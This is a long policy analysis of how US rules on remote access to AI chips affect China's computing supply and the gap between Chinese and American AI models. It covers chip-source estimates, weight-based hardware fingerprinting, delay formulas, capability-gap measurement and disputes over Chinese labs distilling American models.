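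Some of that evidence comes from individual data centres. In a November 2026 analysis of the new rule, ChinaTalk used Epoch's records to track data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam, where the tenants are probably Chinese. These sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. ChinaTalk estimated total Chinese rentals at roughly 1.2 million H100e, about as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

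IFP published its own estimate in October 2026, covering all four sources. According to ServerNews, which relays a South China Morning Post report, IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and forecast 8.8 million in 2027. It expected remote access to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million. IFP attributes about a fifth of supply to smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

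| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range | As of | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | April 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Domestic chips | about 700,000 | – | end of 2025 | derived from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | end of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | about 900,000 | – | 2026 | IFP's share, via Hindustan Times |
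| Remote access | more than 900,000 | – | April 2026 | ChinaTalk's share of its April total |
| Remote access | 1 million | – | 2026 | IFP, via ServerNews |
| Remote access | 1.2 million | – | November 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| All sources | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | April 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| All sources | 4.6 million | – | 2026 | IFP, via ServerNews |
| All sources | about 6 million | – | November 2026 | derived from ChinaTalk |
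| All sources | 8.8 million | – | 2027 (forecast) | IFP, via ServerNews |

Chinese official figures offer a loose check on IFP's estimate. At the end of September 2026 the country had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing power, up 146 percent in a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report from a Chinese industry conference. An exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. The total equals about 2.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, or about 1.3 million if they count 8-bit ones. Both are below IFP's estimate of 3.6 million, which excludes remote access, perhaps because the official count omits smuggled chips.

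Such totals are easy to misuse. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that a figure from China's industry ministry in April 2026 was more than 6,000 times what the Top500 ranking of supercomputers showed for the country. The two numbers aren't comparable, because the ranking lists individual supercomputers and so misses most commercial data centres.

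### Why the rented share runs from a fifth to over a third

Estimates of how much compute China accesses remotely are similar in absolute terms, though they differ as shares of its total compute. In April ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third, and a third of the 2.8 million H100e total is about 930,000. By November it put the share at a fifth, or 1.2 million H100e, while IFP put it at nearly a quarter, or 1 million. The lower percentages therefore don't indicate a fall in renting.

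The main change is in the estimated total. If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of China's supply, the total is about 6 million, more than twice the April figure. Part of that increase is real, since companies kept adding chips in 2026, and part comes from ChinaTalk's new model. The two shares therefore don't show a trend.

The growth in Johor and Batam suggests that ChinaTalk's April estimate of how much computing power Chinese tenants rent was too high. If these tenants took up the 700,000 H100e added there in 2026, and their total by November was 1.2 million, they were renting only about 500,000 at the start of the year. The share ChinaTalk gave in April implies nearly twice that. Either the April estimate included a good deal of capacity elsewhere that tenants have since given up, or it was a guess that was too high.

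ChinaTalk's November article also puts the rented share of "frontier-usable" compute at one third. Leaving out clusters too small for frontier training shrinks the total but hardly affects the rented part, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than domestic ones. On these figures, China has about 3.6 million H100e suitable for frontier training and rents 1.2 million of them.

This narrower total is better for judging the rule's effect on new models, and the wider total is more useful for estimating how many customers Chinese companies can serve. Another reason to separate the two kinds of work is Epoch AI's best guess, in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026), that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and longest stage of training.

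IFP also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China, according to ServerNews. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same ratio for AI computing power in general. That broader claim is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's April count, in which the rest of the world combined had only about six times as much as China.

### What released models reveal about their training chips

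Until late 2026, claims that Chinese developers trained on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips came from officials and unnamed sources. In July, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia GB300 servers and using more of them in Thailand, as Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* recounts. He offered no technical evidence. On 12 November, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit run by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a study that looked for technical evidence in the models themselves.

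DePue's method works only on models whose weights anyone can download. Before training, software fills a new model with random-looking numbers from an algorithm called Philox, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed. A graphics chip divides this job among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects where each number goes in the model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* lists 132 cores for Nvidia's Hopper chips, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300. The same seed therefore produces different arrangements on chips with different core counts. Training changes the numbers, but a trace of the first arrangement survives.

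The researchers searched for the seed and hardware that best reproduced this trace, trying about six trillion combinations, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. Even in a search that large, matches produced by chance would be weak. If one compares a million weights with an unrelated sequence, the correlation will typically be around 0.001, and the best of six trillion unrelated sequences would reach only about 0.007. A correlation well above that is very unlikely to be chance.

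In a stricter test of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers used a real B300 to reproduce 445 complete rows of the model's initial weights bit for bit. An H100 did not give the same result. They confirmed the match for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a rented GB200.

Financial Express reports that they then applied the method to 24 models whose developers had announced their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. No errors in 24 cases gives 95 percent confidence that the error rate for similar models is below about 12 percent. The evidence for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is stronger than this error rate suggests because of the exact reproduction.

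| Hardware reading | Chinese models |
|---|---|
| B200 or B300 (Blackwell) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| GB200 or GB300 (Blackwell) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro, Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash |
| Hopper | Models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun |

Earlier models from DeepSeek and Moonshot also match Hopper chips, so these companies appear to have changed hardware around the start of 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code falls in between, with mostly Hopper-era weights and a small part that matches the B200 or B300. A Hopper match is little evidence of whether the chips were obtained legally, because the H800, which China could once buy legally, leaves the same trace as the H100, which it couldn't.

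The trace shows what type of chip the software used to create the initial weights. A developer could in principle create them on one type of chip and train on another, though there is little obvious reason to do that with a large model. The researchers wrote that the match "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips did the training. The only other explanation they could identify was specially configured AMD hardware, which they ruled out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thought very unlikely for the other five models.

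A Blackwell match also can't show where the chips were or how the developer got access to them. Before the November rule, a Chinese company could generally rent Blackwells in Malaysia without breaking American law, but a Blackwell in Shanghai would almost certainly have arrived illegally. The study found no reports that the companies concerned had American licences for these chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) found no comment from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax or Ant Group. Nvidia had earlier called reports that its chips were being smuggled into China "far-fetched".

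The study fits ChinaTalk's view that renting matters most for frontier work, because four labs released models apparently trained on chips they could only rent or smuggle. But Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai released competitive models in 2026 that appear to have been trained on Hopper chips. Losing access to Blackwells abroad would therefore set back some developers' next models more than others'. The method can't test models whose developers keep the weights private.

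DePue's group estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, and priced some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million. At the group's figure of $70,000 per chip, those clusters would have about 2,900 to 4,300 chips. The group said it was not confident in these numbers, which depend on assumptions about the training runs. If they are roughly right, a flagship training run needs about ten times the access that now requires a licence.

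### How long a delay the rule could cause

Suppose China's compute grows g-fold a year and the rule removes a fraction f of it. What remains, 1 − f, then has to grow back to the old level, which takes

t = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln g years

IFP forecasts growth from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100e, an annual growth factor of g = 1.9. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a separate forecast with almost the same rate, in which the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect China's AI computing power to grow by 87.9 percent in 2026. Rented chips make up a third of frontier-usable compute. If the rule removes all of them, the delay is ln(1.5)/ln(1.9) = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. If it removes half of them, the loss is a sixth of frontier-usable compute and the delay is about 3.4 months.

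The official Chinese growth rate of 146 percent would shorten these delays, because faster-growing supply makes up a loss sooner. The delays are longer in ChinaTalk's model, where the rule sets China's frontier compute back by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented compute it actually stops.

| Share of rented compute stopped | Delay if supply grows 1.9-fold a year | Delay if it grows 2.46-fold a year | ChinaTalk's model, end of 2028 |
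|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 months | 1.2 months | over 2.5 months |
| 50% | 3.4 months | 2.4 months | over 5 months |
| 75% | 5.4 months | 3.8 months | over 7.5 months |
| 100% | 7.6 months | 5.4 months | over 10 months |

The last column extrapolates linearly from ChinaTalk's figure for ten points. ChinaTalk measures only the delay in compute, counting chips installed in clusters of more than 2,000. It expects the gap in model quality to be narrower.

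The formula assumes that the remaining supply grows as fast as the whole would have, which may explain part of the difference. IFP expected renting to nearly trice in 2027, while supply from other sources grew 1.67-fold, from 3.6 million to 6 million H100e. Without renting, China would reach its projected 2026 total of 4.6 million H100e nearly six months late. If the other sources kept growing 1.67-fold a year, it would reach the projected 2027 total of 8.8 million about nine months late. The delay lengthens because the rule would remove the fastest-growing source.

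Renting might not have grown that quickly, though. Before the rule, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected Chinese internet companies' overseas leasing to double by 2029, to nearly four gigawatts, according to ChinaTalk. Compute would grow more than power, because newer chips do more work per watt, but the growth in IFP's forecast still looks much faster. If SemiAnalysis is closer to right, the rule deprives China of less compute in later years than ChinaTalk's model implies.

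Beijing could also make up much of the loss, without further American approval, by letting in the H200s in Hong Kong. They amount to about 600,000 H100e, half of what Chinese companies rent. If officials let them all in and companies installed them in large clusters, a complete end to renting would remove only a sixth of frontier-usable compute, and the delay would be 3.4 months instead of 7.6. Hindustan Times also says these chips could ease the shortage.

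ChinaTalk's model leaves out the rule's stricter checks on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers. These checks could also cut supply. TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually but doesn't know what will happen to data-centre chips.

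Some of the loss began before the rule. In early November, Oracle cancelled a lease that would have supplied Tencent with 100,000 chips for five years, after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had also applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned every application without a decision. Approving them would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad, so returning them may have mattered nearly as much as the rule.

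### How much rented compute the rule will really stop

ChinaTalk says the rule's reach is the largest unknown in its model and accounts for about half the spread in its results. Reach depends on how much renting the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants and how much access continues without a licence. Because these factors multiply, modest losses at each step quickly reduce the rule's reach. In an invented example, the rule covers 95 percent of rented compute, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and 30 percent of the rest continues without a licence. The rule then stops 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 53 percent, of rented compute, and the simple formula gives a delay of about 3.7 months.

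ChinaTalk estimates that, on paper, the rule covers almost all the visible frontier compute that Chinese companies rent. Its main concern is the exception for recommender systems. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, said that a broad reading of it could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, the company behind the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a technology company with "a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. Chips that rank ByteDance's videos can also train its language models.

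BIS would have to find out what each customer is using the chips for, which it can't learn from shipping records. This is somewhat easier because three sites in Johor, two of them DayOne's, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. A few inspectors could cover those sites if the operators and the Malaysian government let them in. Smaller sites that nobody tracks would be harder to inspect.

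Data centres inside the United States are another gap. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify how the rules apply to them. Until BIS does, Chinese companies can replace some of their foreign capacity with capacity in the United States, to the extent that American data centre owners will rent to them.

Licensing is harder to predict. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and hasn't said what factors it will weigh. Its treatment of ByteDance's and Alibaba's requests suggests that it won't grant many, but those requests were for new chips, whereas refusing an existing tenant would mean emptying a data centre that is already running. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule fully, partly because it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has also been accused of stalling an earlier crackdown on diversion,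 and ChinaTalk says President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to bring Jensen Huang back.

Leakage has been documented for longer. Megaspeed has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is now under criminal investigation in the United States. According to Outlook India, an Epoch analysis published in September found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of advanced chips reaching China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. Rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, can stay where they are while the real customer hides behind another company. The new customer checks address this, but suppliers still have to judge whether customers' answers are true.

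Enforcement in the region has begun, but on a much smaller scale than the smuggling. Malaysian customs seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips in October 2026 and 72 in June, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). At eight chips per server, the two seizures come to about 800 chips, compared with Epoch's median estimate of 280,000 smuggled in 2025 alone.

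If DePue's rough numbers are right, the final training run of a model like Kimi K3 used the equivalent of 7,000 to 10,000 H100s, less than one percent of what Chinese companies rent abroad. A rule that stopped 95 percent of this renting would still leave enough for several such runs. But a developer also needs chips for experiments before the final run and to serve customers afterward. These uses take far more capacity over much longer periods, and are harder to hide.

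## How much a shortage of chips slows the models

IFP estimates that the US has about 16 times as much compute as China, yet the best Chinese models are only six or seven months behind American models. Part of the explanation is how analysts measure the gap. The rest is harder to settle because Chinese developers have benefited from better methods, American research and, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, large-scale copying of American models.

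### Measuring the gap in months

Many estimates in months start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from models' scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Few models have taken every test, and a score of 80 percent means little unless one knows how hard the test was. Epoch therefore estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In simplified form:

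expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The capability gap is the time a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 four months later. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, but DeepSeek-V3.2 was still two points below that in December. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

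The latest estimate of the gap is about the same. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, so the gap is probably a little wider.

These figures look more precise than they are. Epoch's range for the Qwen3 model runs from 141.9 to 148.4, so the model may never have caught Gemini 2.5 Pro, or it may already have matched o3. The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught another. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead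 in at least 5 percent of these samples. By that lenient test, open models have lagged by four months since January 2026. The lag is six months if the open model's best estimate has to match the closed model's.

The average difference in that comparison was eight points. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. The frontier has therefore been rising by about 15 points a year, so eight points is a little over six months of progress, which favours the stricter test.

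Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, has reported a gap of only a few percent, based on a ranking of people's preferences. In such rankings, people see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. Both models can answer many of these questions well, so the vote often depends on style. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, though the two are almost six ECI points apart, or nearly five months of progress. On the Elo scale that such rankings commonly use, winning 56 percent of votes is a lead of 42 points, which is less than 3 percent if the ratings are around 1,500.

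Percentage gaps on ordinary benchmarks are also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models within 6 percent of American ones in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. As the best models approach full marks on a test, the gap between their scores has to shrink, even if the weaker ones still need a long time to solve the last few problems.

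The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were level on cyber skills with closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports. The gap can differ by skill, so this finding doesn't contradict a slightly larger gap overall.

All these measures use release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the lead to account for this, based on a personal estimate.

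The measures are also backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes between how long ago the US frontier was at China's current level and how long China will take to reach today's frontier. If chips become scarcer, the time China needs to catch up grows first, while the measured lag can stay at six months for a while.

### IFP's explanation of the gap

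IFP's explanation for the puzzle, according to ChinaTalk, is that compute matters about as much as one would expect, but distillation offsets half of the American advantage. The 16-fold ratio compares the top American labs with the Chinese labs and includes the chips Chinese labs rent abroad. From how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving roughly the gap that Epoch observes.

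Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth 13/4, or 3.25 months. For an American advantage of R times,

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂ R

The 6.5 months that Chinese companies gain from distillation therefore equal two doublings of compute. 80,000 Hours equates this to giving them four times as many chips. They have a sixteenth of the American compute but perform as if they had a quarter.

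In the earlier check on Anthropic's scenarios, a sixteenfold advantage was worth 24 months, but that calculation assumed only that compute grows fourfold each year. Developers also learn to do more with each chip. If efficiency triples every year and Chinese labs pick up the improvements at once, the frontier's effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and a sixteenfold advantage is worth ln 16 / ln 12 = 1.1 years, or about 13 months.

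IFP may have reached its number another way, but if this reading is right, the 13 months apply only if Chinese labs keep up with American methods, through their own work or by learning from others. If they didn't keep up, they would be up to 11 months further behind, a larger effect than IFP attributes to distillation.

The result is also very sensitive to the compute ratio.

| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Left to explain if the gap is 6.5 months | Left to explain if the gap is 9 months |
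|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 1.0 month | nothing |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 4.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 16 times | 13.0 months | 6.5 months | 4.0 months |

The fivefold ratio is the 2025 estimate for national supercomputing capacity that IFP itself cited. The tenfold ratio is close to Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The nine-month gap is Epoch's average of seven months plus ChinaTalk's two. With a fivefold advantage, compute would explain nearly the whole gap, and distillation would hardly be needed.

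A ratio between leading labs is probably more useful here than a national one, but sixteen may still overstate American labs' advantage in training compute, because they use much of their compute to serve customers. 80,000 Hours notes that ChatGPT has more than twice as many weekly users as ByteDance's chatbot has monthly users. American labs also compete with one another, so several of them use chips to run similar experiments.

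IFP's calculation assumes that a doubling is worth the same number of months whatever the starting point. It also makes no allowance for other advantages a follower might have, such as cheaper training data or stolen secrets. ChinaTalk's article suggests that these add something to the 6.5 months.

### What distillation can and can't transfer

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes such authorised uses from adversarial distillation, which American developers accuse Chinese labs of carrying out.

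Distillation saves compute mainly because American developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem repeatedly and training strengthens whatever worked. Many attempts fail, and every attempt uses chips. A developer that collects a stronger model's successful solutions avoids much of this trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms use more than half their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) adds that the American company's chips generate the answers, which frees the Chinese developer's chips for other work.

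The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which in January 2025 used its reasoning model R1 to train smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compares these models' results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
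| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to its teacher, while the smallest fell far behind. Epoch estimates that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA but orders of magnitude on a mathematics test, so the estimated saving depends heavily on the benchmark. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch thinks the saving is probably several-fold but less than tenfold. IFP's factor of four fits that range, but the agreement is weak support because IFP also calibrated its estimate against the R1 experiments, and Epoch calls the evidence patchy.

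Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the biggest gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Beren works at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils because model outputs are much cheaper than data from human experts. If Beren is right, Chinese labs still need many chips of their own after distilling what they can from other models.

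### The accusations and the denials

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American labs, Asia Times reports. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these, mostly about agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps.

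Anthropic's September report gave much larger figures. It found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and it attributed about 151 million of them to Alibaba, over three months. OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in the summer over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. OpenAI also linked an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning partly to people associated with Moonshot.

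Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot denies distillation explains the gains in Kimi K3 and told Chinese media that they came from changes to the model's architecture. Several other leading Chinese labs also reject the claim that their progress rests on distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) defends distillation as a widely accepted industry technique. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge that the labs broke their terms of access.

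Outsiders can't check the companies' attributions, and both would gain from limits on Chinese rivals. Still, detailed counts from Anthropic's own servers are better evidence than a general suspicion, and at least one Chinese lab has very likely used such a cheap source of data.

The number of messages a lab sent is a poor guide to the quality of its models, though Anthropic can count only the messages it detects. Alibaba sent about five-sixths of the messages in the September report, yet the leading Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reviewed what the three labs in the February report had used Claude for and found the likely impact "very mixed".

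Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued in written testimony to the House committee that distillation explains only part of Chinese progress. He also said Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, are short of compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft is closer to IFP's view, estimating that the gap could almost double without distillation. The evidence supports a benefit of some months from distillation, but not a figure as exact as 6.5 months.

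One lab's gains can also reach the others. CNAS points out that once a Chinese developer's model has acquired an American model's skills, other Chinese developers can distil from the Chinese model. The newsletter AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* cites people in the industry who say DeepSeek's open releases have a similar effect, because they give other labs a strong base model to improve through post-training. This is hearsay, but it would help explain how companies with little compute stay near the frontier.

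### Efficiency gains and the lower cost of following

People who argue that clever engineering can replace chips usually cite DeepSeek's earlier models. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with 3.4 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 almost two years earlier. An updated V3 from March 2025 scored 136.5 on the ECI, compared with 125.8 for the original GPT-4.

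In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why such results don't mean the leader has lost its advantage. When efficiency improves, more developers can reach an existing level of capability because it takes less compute, but the best-supplied developers can also do more with the chips they already have. If a new method triples efficiency, a lab with 10^25 operations can do what used to take 3 × 10^25. A rival with 16 times as much compute can do what used to take 4.8 × 10^26, so the ratio between them is still 16.

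A shortage therefore matters less only if Chinese labs find improvements that American labs don't have or can't use. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect this. Experiments take chips, and some of the best ideas help most in large training runs. American labs also tend to pay better. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so their inventions spread to American rivals.

R1 was the most striking case, nearly matching OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, on some benchmarks. Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. DeepSeek's claim of a $6 million training cost, which left out earlier experiments, helped wipe almost $600 billion off Nvidia's value in a day. But OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, and reasoning methods were new and improving fast.

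Heim argued around then that DeepSeek's success was weak evidence about how well the controls worked, since the company had reportedly stocked up on Nvidia chips before the rules tightened. He said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that the controls' effect would grow as frontier systems came to need far more than the roughly 20,000 chips used at the time.

Training compute alone predicts the scores of individual models rather poorly. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored 145.1 and was trained with about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Epoch's speculative estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is more than a hundred times as high, but Grok 4 scored only 2.3 points more. xAI seems to have used its compute inefficiently. A company with fewer chips couldn't have made the same mistake, but the comparison also shows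 that labs can get similar results with very different amounts of compute.

Developers that trail the leaders also have some advantages. They can see from a rival's success which ideas are worth pursuing. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Followers can also pay less for training materials. According to ChinaTalk, frontier labs pay a premium for new datasets and for practice environments used in reinforcement learning, and sellers often offer these more widely and at much lower prices some months later.

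Even so, followers don't seem to skip much of the research. Epoch AI found from the accounts MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed before listing their shares that final training runs made up a minority of their research compute, as at OpenAI. A company that could copy proven recipes should need fewer experiments and devote a larger share of its compute to final runs. A copied idea also needs a new training run, and if that takes three months, American labs have had three more months to advance.

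The gap also varies with the stage of a research cycle. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how one lab jumps ahead with a new idea and the others then work out how to copy it. It finds that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. A gap measured late in a cycle will look small, regardless of the supply of chips.

### The first releases after November 2026

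The November rule came soon after American labs had tightened their defences against distillation, so the next Chinese models are an early test of both. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was behind schedule, according to Lin. One Reuters source said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that if the company loses all its computing power abroad, the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Tencent had already told investors that its next model would take longer.

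These reports fit the view that chips matter, but they prove little so far. A model due in November would have finished most of its training before the rule took effect, and existing data centres have until February to get a licence. Z.ai may still have lost capacity early. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in the region since the rule, which suggests that some operators or tenants acted before the deadline. The delay may also be unrelated to chips, since models are often late. Disrupted distillation is another possible cause, as Anthropic had named Z.ai among the firms whose distillation it disrupted in September.

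Chan told VOA that measures against distillation should affect some labs sooner, because those labs rely on distilled data in post-training for releases between flagships. He expected limits on remote access to mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad than other Chinese developers do. These remarks, and ChinaTalk's view that Chinese labs have copied most in agentic coding, suggest how to tell which of the two measures is slowing a lab.

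| | Loss of rented compute | Loss of distilled data |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Later or smaller flagship models | Weaker updates between flagships |
| When it should appear | Mostly after 17 February 2027 | From autumn 2026 |
| Developers most exposed | Moonshot, Alibaba | Those that relied most on American models' outputs |
| Skills most affected | Fairly general | Agentic coding |

IFP's formula implies that Chinese models would fall roughly 1.9 months further behind if Chinese labs lost all their rented chips. These chips provide about a third of the compute the labs can use for frontier work, so losing them would increase the American compute advantage by half, or 0.58 of a doubling. The earlier estimate of 7.6 months was for how long China's stock of chips would take to recover, not for the added delay to its models. A single company could be delayed much more than the average.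 By the same formula, a lab that lost 80 percent of its compute would fall 7.5 months further behind.

If Moonshot moved to yearly releases, its users would on average be three months further behind the frontier, even if each model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before. Its newest model is three months old on average with a release every six months, and would be six months old on average with a release every twelve.

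IFP estimates that ending distillation completely would set Chinese labs back 6.5 months, more than three times as long as ending renting would. But American labs probably can't end it. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, and about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. A 90 percent cut would leave a lab in MiniMax's position with 10 billion tokens, which is still above that amount, but a 99 percent cut would leave it with 1 billion. Distillers could therefore lose a little or a lot of the benefit, depending on where in Anthropic's range the cut falls.

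Distillers can adapt, too. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and OpenAI says testers' success rate in recovering it fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. But customers can still see a coding model's edits and tool calls, and a Chinese lab can run the code to check which solutions work. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through overseas intermediaries, and some sell their users' conversations as training data. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distill. Labs also keep the data they have already collected, so the effect of blocking distillation should grow gradually as American models advance beyond that data.

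Tom's Hardware puts the gap at up to nine months if both kinds of restriction hold. Artificial Analysis's index already shows a wide difference, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Some of that difference has causes unrelated to chips in Malaysia. The index recently added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, and American companies released new models.

A gap in months also doesn't measure how many people can use a model. Heim suggested that controls might affect developers' ability to serve users before they affected training. Reasoning models make this worse because they write out long chains of intermediate steps, so each question occupies a chip for longer. In ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares compute to factory equipment and argues that controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single training run.

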